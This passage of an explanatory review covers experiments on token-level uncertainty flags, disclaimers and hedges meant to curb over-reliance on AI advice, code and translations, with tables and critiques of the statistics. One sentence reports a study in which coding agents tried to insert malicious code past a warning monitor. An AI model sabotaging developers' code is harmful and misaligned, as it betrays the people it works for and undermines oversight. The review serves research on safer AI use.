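- *Relative LLM reliance* is the share of cases with right advice in which the person switched to it.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person did not follow it.
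- The *appropriate reliance ratio* is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, or relative LLM reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance). A ratio of 1 means that people follow wrong advice as often as right advice.

With plain advice, the first two ratios were 0.66 and 0.44. People followed 66% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, so the appropriate reliance ratio was only 1.17. (The published ratios come from unrounded figures.)

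| Reasoning questions | Plain | Disclaimer | Flagged words | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative LLM reliance | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Right advice followed minus wrong advice followed | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

People who saw flags followed wrong advice 18 points less often than people who saw plain advice, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed right advice 14 points less often, and their appropriate reliance ratio was higher (1.35 compared with 1.17), but both of these differences could be due to chance.

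The ratio can also rise when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the plain-advice group had followed both right and wrong advice 16 points less often, its rates would have been 50% and 40% and its ratio 1.25. The gap between the two rates (last row of the table) would still have been ten points. Flags widened that gap by only four points, so most of their effect was to make people rely less on all advice, right or wrong.

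This loss does little harm when half the advice is wrong, but it could be harmful if the advice were more accurate. If the AI were right in 90% of the cases where it disagreed with someone, the rates in the table imply that people would make the appropriate choice about whether to follow it 64% of the time with plain advice, 53% with flags and 70% with the disclaimer.

Many people who rejected wrong advice kept a wrong answer of their own, since only 36% of first answers to the reasoning questions were right. After the advice, 46% of answers were right, with no significant differences between the groups. If people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it, 62% of answers would have been right.

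Of the 12 comparisons with plain advice, three on the reasoning questions and nine on the jars, only one showed a significantly better appropriate reliance ratio, and it was for the disclaimer (p = 0.04). With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. The p-values also appear to be one-sided, since groups with identical ratios got values near 0.5, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test would roughly double the 0.04. The researchers compared each version only with plain advice, so they did not show that the disclaimer worked better than the flags. I would take the result as a reason to include a disclaimer group in future tests of flags, not as proof that disclaimers work better.

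### Why flags lowered reliance on right advice too

One of the reasoning questions concerned a supernova seen in 1987. Theory predicts that the explosion left a neutron star, but sensitive instruments have found none, and the passage concludes that the theory is wrong. People had to choose the fact that would most strengthen this argument. The right choice was that such instruments have detected neutron stars much farther away, which suggests that they would have found this one if it existed.

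One piece of wrong advice was based on a different fact, that this was the first supernova scientists could observe in progress. According to the advice, they could therefore test their theories "with unprecedented accuracy". The mistake is to assume that scientists who can watch an explosion can also detect what it leaves behind, and no single word contains that mistake. A token-probability detector might flag "unprecedented" because "greater" would have fitted as well, but leave the faulty inference unmarked because the rest of the wording is predictable.

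The way the researchers prepared the wrong advice may have made the flags even less useful. They acknowledge that they "artificially manipulated the recommendation". If they did this by telling the model which option to defend, the instruction would have led the model to give that option a high probability, however bad it was. They also note that, in work on AI-written code, how likely a person is to edit a word was a better signal than token probability.

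A reader who doubts a flagged word also needs a way to check it. The car shoppers could search again, but Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, and the participants could not ask the AI follow-up questions. They could reread the passage, which contained everything they needed, but a flag on a word like "unprecedented" would not have shown them which step to reconsider. It was easier to trust the whole explanation less, which would reduce reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

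The disclaimer contained a request to verify the advice, which people in this experiment could do only by thinking the argument through again. It may have worked better on these questions because it didn't draw attention to irrelevant words. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt habitual reliance. Their experiment can't test either explanation.

### A weaker pattern in the estimates

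In the jar task, people could move part of the way towards the advice. The researchers measured this with the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who first guesses 300, gets advice of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. The researchers calculated the reliance ratios three times, counting a person as relying on the advice if the weight was above 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99. Advice counted as good if it would improve the person's own estimate, even if it was far from the true count.

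People moved at least partly towards good advice about as often with flags (93%) as with plain advice (91%), but they adopted it completely significantly less often (30% against 47%). The appropriate reliance ratio was slightly higher with flags than with plain advice at the first two cut-offs (1.20 against 1.07, and 1.37 against 1.32) and lower at the third (1.34 against 1.45), but none of these three differences was significant. The ratio with the disclaimer did not differ significantly from the ratio with plain advice either.

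Moving an estimate only part of the way towards an uncertain number is sensible, but it did not make the estimates more accurate. The average error across all groups was 46% before the advice and 47% after it. No version of the advice did significantly better than the plain one.

Flagging words in the chickpea advice could have helped participants only a little. One version assumed that the jar was 12 cm high and 7 cm wide, divided its volume by that of a chickpea and got 887. The true count was 403. The calculation ignored the air between the chickpeas, and a flag couldn't mark that error because the advice had no words about it. Allowing for 35% air would still give about 577, so the assumed sizes must have been wrong too. A flag on "12 cm" would have helped someone who could measure the jar, but participants had only photographs.

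### Confidence, ratings and time

People rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the reasoning questions, they gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made an appropriate decision. This held for all groups combined, but the difference was significant on its own only in the flagged group. With the disclaimer, people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice. The flags made people more hesitant to follow the AI but did not make them less sure of their mistakes.

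At the end, people rated how much the advice had increased their confidence, how accurate it seemed and how helpful it was. All four groups gave positive ratings, and the plain-advice group gave the highest. Only the flagged group gave significantly lower ratings on all three. Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that their flags caused too much doubt, and suggest also marking high-confidence words in green. But a lower accuracy rating was reasonable, because the advice was wrong half the time on the reasoning questions.

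People also spent significantly longer on flagged advice than on plain advice in both tasks, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. The disclaimer added little time. The extra time spent on flagged advice did not improve accuracy.

### Hedging phrases

A hedging phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" applies to a whole answer, like a disclaimer, but it can appear on only some answers, like a flag. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such phrases on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers with links. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed them to a fictional "AI system A".

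One of these groups saw answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The AI was wrong on four of the eight questions. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
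|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Agreement with the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy and lowered the other three measures, compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the four. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters, but when they compared the two kinds of hedge directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 85% of unhedged answers and 71% of hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group, where agreement fell from 80% to 73%.

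Random hedges could improve accuracy because the AI was wrong so often that almost any drop in reliance on it was likely to help. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52% on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% on questions it got right. At those rates, random hedges would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which reduced accuracy more on questions the AI got right, the threshold is about 56%. These figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis of four questions of each kind. A system that hedged mainly when it was wrong should do much better, but it would need a good way to detect its errors.

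On the questions the AI got wrong, 65% of people who had no AI answered correctly, compared with 33% of people who saw AI answers without hedges. People who saw hedged answers still did worse than those who had no AI.

The hedges seem to have led to some checking. In the first-person group, people said they had run their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. These self-reports may be unreliable, since people in the three groups with AI said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but the logs recorded clicks for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the links' titles. One participant assumed that the AI was right whenever a title agreed with it.

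Stronger hedges can have far larger effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answers to trivia questions, depending on the opening words. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". The medical answers also gave an explanation with sources, which probably reassured people despite the hedge. Agreement is also a looser measure than reliance, because it includes people who checked and found the AI was right.

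Microsoft now offers first-person hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that", as a design pattern for AI products. It advises developers to test these hedges with their own users because measures against over-reliance can backfire.

### The same warning on every answer

A general warning helped people tell true answers from false ones in an experiment by Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed each of 419 people 18 questions with answers generated by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a minor hallucination and six a major one. For one question, the true answer was "white", the minor version said "pale violet hue", and the major version said neon green and mentioned a secret kept by space agencies. About half the people saw this warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

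| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating of true answers (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Accuracy rating of minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Accuracy rating of major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucinations detected | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and left ratings of true ones unchanged. All 18 answers carried the same warning, so people couldn't have used it to tell which were false. It probably made them apply what they already knew. When asked how they had recognised hallucinations, most people mentioned claims they couldn't verify, logical errors or a lack of common sense. This kind of scrutiny works best on errors that sound odd, and the warning did have a somewhat larger effect on major hallucinations than on minor ones.

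Even with the warning, people missed about two thirds of the minor hallucinations. Nahar and colleagues counted an answer as detected if people rated it 1 or 2 out of 5, so rating at random would have given a detection rate of 40%. People did worse than that on minor hallucinations because they tended to believe them. With the warning, people clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but it had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared them.

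Two thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, and the researchers asked participants to rate the accuracy of each one. In ordinary use, most answers are right and people are trying to finish a task. Warnings have done less well in settings closer to ordinary use. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) describes a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to make diagnoses. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how often the students took ChatGPT's advice. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

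### What each can do, and how long it lasts

A general warning doesn't depend on a detector, so it also covers errors that a detector would miss, such as a false date that the model repeats with full confidence, a faulty argument made of unremarkable words, or an omitted fact. But it applies equally to every answer, so it can't help someone with ten minutes and a 20-page report decide what to check. A flag can help with that decision if the detector is good enough and the reader has some way to check. The reasoning questions met neither condition well, which is one reason not to generalise from them to web search or documents with sources.

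Blanchard and colleagues suggest a middle option, which is to tell people what kinds of mistakes a system tends to make. They cite a study of three tasks in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. The car shoppers could have been warned that an AI tool often confuses cargo space with the seats up and cargo space with the seats down. That warning would not have depended on the probability of a particular number, but someone has to discover such a pattern before people can be warned about it.

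People may also stop noticing a warning that never changes, an effect known as *habituation*. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested real-time warnings about chatbot risks, notes that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings. It recommends limiting redundant warnings and calls for longer trials in everyday use. Participants saw the disclaimer from Bo and colleagues four times, and the one from Nahar and colleagues 18 times in about 15 minutes, so neither experiment can show what happens after months of daily use. The medical students may already have been used to ChatGPT's standard warning, which could explain why it had no effect on them.

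Asking people whether they still notice a disclaimer is unlikely to show whether they do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people about short advisory texts, some with a disclaimer and some without. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.26 out of 5 when it was in a banner at the top, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

Readers should be slower to tune out flags than a fixed sentence, because flags appear in different places and a reader can learn something new from each one. That advantage shrinks if many flags are false alarms. Bo and colleagues suggest making disclaimers less predictable too, by working them into the conversation or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Showing them selectively would require a detector, as flagging does, and readers would get no warning about the errors it missed.

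## Flagged tokens in AI-written code

Programmers can check flagged code by running it, whereas people who saw flagged words in advice on law-school questions had no way to check them. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of flags on AI-written code. One kind marked tokens that the model had given a low probability, and the other marked tokens that programmers were likely to edit. (A *token* is a word or piece of a word, or in code a symbol such as `>=`.) Flags on improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over code without flags. Flags on likely edits made programmers faster than flags on improbable tokens did, and perhaps faster than no flags, but it is unclear whether those flags made the code more correct.

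### Improbable tokens and likely edits

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, give an example in which GPT-4o got a single token wrong. The program should move the digits of a number to the right and bring those that fall off the end back to the front, so 123 moved by 1 becomes 312. If the shift is greater than the number of digits, it should reverse the digits instead. This short version contains the same kind of error:

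```
def circular_shift(x, shift):
    digits = str(x)
    if shift >= len(digits):
        return digits[::-1]
    return digits[-shift:] + digits[:-shift]
```

The third line should have `>` where it has `>=`. Moving 123 by 3 should give 123 again, but this program returns 321.

Suppose the model gave the name `digits` a probability of 20%, because `s` or `text` would have worked as well, and gave the incorrect `>=` a probability of 90%. A detector based on token probability would flag the harmless name and miss the error. It would not always fail this way, since comparison signs were often among the improbable tokens in the code that Vasconcelos and colleagues used.

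To find the tokens that a programmer would have to change or delete, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked nine programmers to correct AI-written code, with six working on each task. The programmers had *unit tests*, small programs that run the code on sample inputs and check the results. The researchers flagged every token that at least four of the six had edited. In the other display, they flagged tokens with a probability below about 69%, which coloured almost the same amount of code.

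The study's *edit model* only counted corrections to the code that participants would later see, so it couldn't predict edits to new code. As a detector, it was probably close to the best possible. A general edit model would need logs of many AI suggestions and what programmers did with them, which companies that sell coding tools already collect. Those logs would include stylistic changes and miss errors that programmers overlooked.

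Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) predicted edits without logs in *R-U-SURE?*. They had a model write several versions of a program and treated each as something the user might want. Their software then flagged the parts of a suggestion that the user would probably have to change.

Gros and Devanbu had stronger models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible, then tested how well detectors identified the changed tokens. Token probability had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.61 on code from GPT-4o and 0.52 on code from a smaller model. Comparing the code with five other versions scored 0.73 and 0.74. Detectors trained on the internal activity of a language model scored 0.76 and 0.79, but on GPT-4o's code they fell to between 0.52 and 0.68 when the test problems came from a collection they had not trained on.

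### Results with 30 programmers

The 30 participants in the main experiment worked for a large American technology company and had some experience with Python. Each corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex, a model from 2022, and saw a different display for each one. The researchers randomised the task order and which display went with each task. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run the unit tests whenever they liked.

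| | No flags | Improbable tokens flagged | Likely edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Flagged tokens edited | – | 26% | 65% |
| Unflagged tokens edited | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of the code (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
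| Usefulness of the flags (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Ranked the tool first | 9 people | 8 people | 13 people |

People were about a minute faster with flags on likely edits than with flags on improbable tokens, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They were about 40 seconds faster than with plain code, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). The time limit probably made both differences look smaller, because most people ran out of time with the other two displays.

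Differences in correctness were not significant. With only 30 attempts per display, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 25 points, so the 12-point gain over plain code could be due to chance or could understate a real improvement. On two of the three tasks, everyone who finished early passed all the tests, so the scores there largely reflect who finished in time. People also learned from failed tests that something was wrong. The flags could help them find the error, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether flags would make someone suspicious of code that seemed to work.

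People edited 65% of the tokens flagged as likely edits, compared with 47% of the same tokens when they saw no flags, an increase of about 18 points. Flagging improbable tokens raised edits to those tokens only from 23% to 26%. In the law-school experiment, flags had made people more reluctant to follow advice in general. Programmers may have been less easily misled because they could see that a flagged word such as `def`, which begins a Python function, was correct, or run the code to find out.

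People also added significantly less code when likely edits were flagged than when they saw plain code. Adding less code is an advantage only if the result is correct. One program converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a "0" to every answer. Deleting the flagged "0" made the program pass the tests, but it still failed in a special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who had likely edits flagged submitted this incomplete fix, as did three of ten with improbable tokens flagged and two of eleven with plain code. Among those who submitted it, the people who had seen the flagged "0" did so sooner on average, which may be a sign of over-reliance on the flags, though the numbers are tiny.

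Participants rated flags on likely edits as more useful than flags on improbable tokens, but their average rating for the edit flags was only neutral. Ratings of workload and of the code itself did not differ significantly. Participants' rankings of the displays depended heavily on the code that came with each one, and no two displays differed significantly. One person's top choice was the tool that flagged improbable tokens, because it "gave me Python code that worked".

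The experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues ran at Microsoft doesn't establish that flagging tokens likely to be edited reduces over-reliance on AI. They say this benefit remains to be demonstrated. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting* now presents these flags as a way to reduce over-reliance.

### What the programmers wanted

The researchers also showed participants sketches of other designs. A single score for the whole program was unpopular because it didn't help anyone find the error. Most preferred flags on particular tokens, though some suggested marking whole lines or blocks. Several worried about clutter, and one said, "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me". Many liked the idea of darker colours for greater uncertainty, but almost everyone disliked exact percentages.

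Participants also asked for explanations, because they could not tell from a flag whether to delete the token, change it or add something. They wanted to control how many flags appeared and when the tool updated them. Most saw little use in a list of replacement tokens, because they could make such small changes faster themselves, but thought alternatives for a whole line or block might help. Participants noticed that a flag on existing code cannot mark a missing case. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking such omissions in the margin.

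### Later studies of marked code

Replacement tokens proved more useful when they came with explanations. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding tool that flags important choices, lists alternatives and explains how each would change the program. In early trials, flagging every uncertain token had overwhelmed people, so the researchers used a second model to judge whether the alternatives would change what the program did, and gave those choices more weight. In the digit-moving program, such a tool might ignore the name `digits` but flag `>=`, despite its high probability, if `>` was among the alternatives.

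Eighteen people, mostly students, completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary tool that offered up to five complete versions of the code. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security. People's code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary tool, a 31% reduction. Every solution to the password task written with the ordinary tool protected the passwords poorly, whereas HiLDe's alternatives included stronger methods.

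This result is more relevant to unnoticed errors than the one from Vasconcelos and colleagues, because nearly all the programs passed their basic tests whether or not they were secure. But the flags came with alternatives and explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the flags contributed. People took about 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary tool. They were about equally confident in their solutions with both tools, although their code was safer with HiLDe. The paper reports that HiLDe increased trust in AI-written code, but the average trust scores it gives are lower with HiLDe (3.39) than with the ordinary tool (3.72).

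Trust ratings and behaviour also diverged in a study of code review. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people whether to accept changes to existing programs. People trusted the AI most when it highlighted and explained the code behind its recommendation, rating their trust at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.77 when it gave only written comments. But they followed fewer of its recommendations with highlights (77%) than without them (89%). Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the recommendations matched the projects' real decisions, so the study could not test whether highlights help people reject bad advice.

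These experiments used short pieces of code, whereas current coding agents can change many files at once. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents. Flags could help them decide where to look. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues worked with 17 developers to design a review tool that marks risk by file as well as by line. In a follow-up survey of 43 people, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. The respondents had only watched an animated demonstration, though, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops.

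No published experiment appears to have tested token flags on code written by a current coding agent. The closest evidence is about sabotage warnings. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 developers worked for about five hours with agents that tried to insert malicious code, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitoring program warned them. False alarms can also make warnings less useful. In *Closing the Gap* (2024), 17 Microsoft developers tried an AI tool that flags security flaws in their own projects, but it raised too many false alarms to be practical.

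### From code to prose

Token probability should have the same weakness in prose, which usually allows even more ways than code to say the same thing. Flags based on token probability worked better in the car-shopping experiment than on the law-school questions, probably in part because the car tool flagged only measurements, which can be worded in few ways. A prose tool that has only token probabilities would probably work better if it flagged only numbers, names and dates.

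Flags on likely edits are harder to transfer to prose. The nine programmers were trying to make code pass tests, so most of their edits corrected errors. People also edit prose for tone, length and taste. Given the sentence that Marie Curie "won the Nobel Prize in 1901", an editor might change "won" to "received" and leave the wrong year, because nothing about it looks odd. A model trained on such edits would learn to flag "won" instead of the year. Better training data would come from people who had corrected the text against reliable sources, which takes far more work than collecting logs.

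Flags may also need to cover more text in prose than in code. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out that a few tokens can decide whether a program works, which is a good reason to flag tokens in code. A false claim in prose often takes several words, and a reader needs to know which claim to check. Checking prose is also slower, because a programmer can run a test in seconds while a reader has to find a source and judge whether it supports the sentence.

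Detectors trained on code may have some use for prose. Gros and Devanbu tested one trained only on code on 1,200 answers from a collection of hallucinations in ordinary text, and it had an AUROC of 0.72. Its confidence scores were too high until the researchers adjusted them with examples from the collection. The detector rated each answer as a whole, so the test does not show whether it could identify which words to flag.

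## Flagged errors in machine translation

In the code experiment, flags on tokens that other programmers had corrected worked better than flags on improbable tokens. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) similarly flagged text that professional translators had corrected, but found little advantage over automatic flags. Editors fixed more planted errors with flags of any kind than without them, but did not find the flags useful. The flags had no consistent effect on speed or on other errors.

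Suppose a leaflet says "Take the tablets twice a day", and a program translates it into Italian as:

> Prendere le compresse due volte a **settimana**.

Suppose a machine translation from English into Italian wrongly contains the word for "week", and that word is flagged. An editor who knows both languages sees the mistake at once and can correct it, but a doctor who knows no Italian learns only that one word may be wrong. If a program translates the sentence back into English (*back-translation*), the doctor can compare the result, "Take the tablets twice a week", with the original. Readers like this doctor seem to gain little from flags on the foreign text and more from back-translation.

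### Twenty-four editors and three kinds of flags

Sarti and colleagues hired 42 professional translators. Six corrected the machine translations in advance to supply the human-made flags, 24 edited in the main experiment, and 12 judged the results. Half of each group worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, about 8,700 English words in 64 documents. The translations came from NLLB, an openly available model.

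The researchers ranked the 24 editors by speed in a trial round, then randomly assigned them so that each condition had fast, average and slow editors. That left three Italian and three Dutch editors per condition:

- One group saw no flags.
- Another saw flags from XCOMET-XXL, a detector that its developers had trained on errors marked by people.
- A third saw flags based on the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts switched off, and flagged words whose probabilities varied a lot.
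- The last group saw human-made flags, on text that at least two of the three advance translators had changed.

The editing program logged every keystroke. Afterwards, the judges marked the remaining errors in 148 segments, mostly single sentences, and scored each segment from 0 to 100.

### Speed and edits

No kind of flag made editors consistently faster, and differences between individual editors were much larger than differences between conditions. The researchers compared each editor's speed with flags to their speed in a final round without them. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the editors were slower with flags, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster, some three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a flag on a medical term can lead an editor to check terminology, while an awkward phrase in a post takes seconds to fix. The round without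 flags used different documents and always came last, which could also have affected these comparisons.

They also write that flags made the Italian editors faster. But their statistical model predicts editing time, and its coefficients are positive, which appears to mean that flags slowed the editors down.

The next table gives the share of characters that editors changed. The shares for unflagged text follow from the published ratios.

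| | No flags | Trained detector | Model uncertainty | Human-made flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian: all text | 5% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| Italian: flagged text | – | 28% | 25% | 37% |
| Italian: unflagged text | – | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Dutch: all text | 14% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Dutch: flagged text | – | 24% | 20% | 26% |
| Dutch: unflagged text | – | 7% | 8% | 6% |

Editors were between two and five times as likely to change flagged text as unflagged text. But many flags were on text that needed changing anyway, so the researchers checked how much of the same text was changed by editors who saw no flags. In Italian, those editors changed 18% of the text that the human-made flags covered, while editors who saw the flags changed 37%. In Dutch, the figures were 28% without flags and 26% with them, so the flags did not prompt extra edits there. Dutch editors without flags also changed 11%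 or 12% of the text outside the flags. This was about 1.5 times the share changed by editors with flags, or more, possibly because editors with flags read the rest of the page less critically.

Sarti and colleagues suggest a cultural difference between Italian and Dutch translators. Each condition had three editors, however, so it is at least as likely that the three Italians who worked without flags happened to edit lightly. That would make the other Italian groups look eager to edit by comparison, and would explain why they changed so much more of the unflagged text.

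### The errors that remained

| Average per editor, 148 segments | Before editing | No flags | Trained detector | Model uncertainty | Human-made flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian: all errors | 150 | 98 | 99 | 119 | 44 |
| Italian: major errors | 55 | 19 | 28 | 42 | 6 |
| Dutch: all errors | 134 | 101 | 134 | 84 | 120 |
| Dutch: major errors | 39 | 24 | 30 | 18 | 32 |

Human-made flags did best by far in Italian, where editors who saw them left fewer than half as many errors as editors without flags. In Dutch, editors with human-made flags left more errors than editors without flags, and uncertainty flags did best. Averaged across the two languages, editors left about 100 errors without flags, 82 with human-made flags, 102 with uncertainty flags and 117 with flags from the trained detector.

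These error counts are weak evidence for ranking the four conditions, because one careful or careless editor could shift them a lot and because they depend partly on taste. In the Dutch group with the trained detector, 41 of the 134 errors were minor complaints about readability, twice as many as in the group without flags.

The judges' quality scores differed even less. Editing raised most segments close to the top of the scale in all four conditions, though editors without flags seemed to do slightly worse on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues chart the median gains by the segments' starting quality but don't give an overall average for each condition.

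The effect of flags was clearer on planted errors. The researchers had inserted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers, reversed meanings and wrong acronyms, into the translations for both languages. Editors fixed 44% of them without flags, 60% with either kind of automatic flag, and 63% with human-made flags. Three of the 13 were wrong acronyms in one document, and no editor without flags corrected any of them. Those three account for more than half of the gain from the uncertainty flags and from the human-made ones.

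Flagging more of the planted errors did not lead to more corrections. The uncertainty flags marked all 13 in both languages, while the other two kinds marked nearly two thirds, yet the correction rates were almost the same. Even when every planted error had a flag, editors left 40% uncorrected. One planted error was a deleted negation, so a flag could mark only the words around the gap. Two of the six editors with uncertainty flags restored the meaning, compared with three of the six without flags.

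### What the editors thought

Most editors considered the flags fairly accurate but not useful for speed or quality. Most also said the flags had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results on planted errors suggest that the flags helped more than the editors thought. Several called the flags "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some had noticed unflagged errors, so they decided to ignore the colours and check every sentence. Only one editor with human-made flags said they made the work faster and easier.

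Editors rated the human-made flags and the automatic ones almost the same. Each editor rated only one kind, so they might still have been able to tell the two apart side by side. But everyone had used the trained detector in the trial round, so they should have noticed a large improvement in the main task.

### Whether a better detector would be enough

An earlier experiment had suggested that flags would become useful once detectors were accurate enough. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) asked 16 professional translators and a student to correct 32 machine-translated German sentences. Some flags came from a real detector with an F1 of 63.5%. The rest were simulated to match detectors with an F1 of 75%, 85% or 95%. The average helpfulness rating was 1.5 out of 9 for the real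 detector's flags, and 3.25, 7 and 8 for the simulated ones, in order of accuracy. People also worked faster with the better flags, and their translations were closer to a reference version. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that detectors need an F1 of at least 80%.

Shenoy and colleagues' experiment had no condition without flags, so it could not show that even the best flags were better than none. The measure of quality also favoured accurate flags. The simulated flags came from correct labels for the same data that supplied the reference translation, so following them would tend to bring a translation closer to that reference. The researchers acknowledge this and call for human judgments of quality.

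*QE4PE* makes it less likely that more accurate flags alone would be enough, as Sarti and colleagues also conclude. But their human-made flags show only the most that a detector could achieve by agreeing perfectly with a panel of three translators. The panel didn't flag more than a third of the planted errors, and some of its changes were probably matters of taste. Editors who saw no flags didn't change most of the text that the panel had flagged.

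Disagreement between experts limits any detector that learns from them. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared several rounds of human error marking on the same translations. Agreement between rounds on where the errors were reached an F1 of at most 0.51, and four language models agreed with the humans at 0.39 to 0.44. These scores come from a different test, but an F1 of 0.80 may be impossible for the full range of translation errors, because no single set of flags can match annotators who disagree. Agreement was higher on major errors than on minor ones, so a detector that flagged only clear mistakes of meaning, and caught nearly all of them, might help editors more than the human-made flags did, though *QE4PE* did not test one.

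Another partial explanation for the small gains is that these editors could already find errors unaided. A professional editor has to compare every sentence with the original anyway, so a flag saves little searching. But editors without flags left 56% of the planted errors in place, so they had plenty of room to improve. They often failed to notice swapped numbers that they had the skill to recognise.

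### When marking errors is the whole job

Flags may save experts more effort when they are marking errors than when they are correcting them. Experts can accept an accurate flag as their own mark, but they still have to find the right words to correct the error.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave evaluators translations in which a detector had already marked possible errors. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of quality. The detector's own marks add to the number of errors the time is divided by, so the time per text may have fallen less.

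In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had 18 professional translators review error marks on news translations without telling them who had made the marks. The translators kept 81% to 83% of their own earlier marks unchanged, 62% to 67% of their colleagues' marks and 48% of those from AI systems. They evidently responded to differences between human and machine marks, even though the editors in *QE4PE* rated both kinds similarly.

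Starting from AI marks also brought the translators' work closer to a carefully reviewed human version, and took 2% to 12% less time than starting from scratch. Most of the benefit of reviewing came from finding errors that the first pass had missed. With AI marks, translators added nearly two new marks for every existing one, so they kept searching the unmarked text. They also removed most of the marks that the researchers had deliberately put on correct words. But the same translators had also annotated these texts from scratch, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the texts twice.

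### Readers who cannot judge the translation

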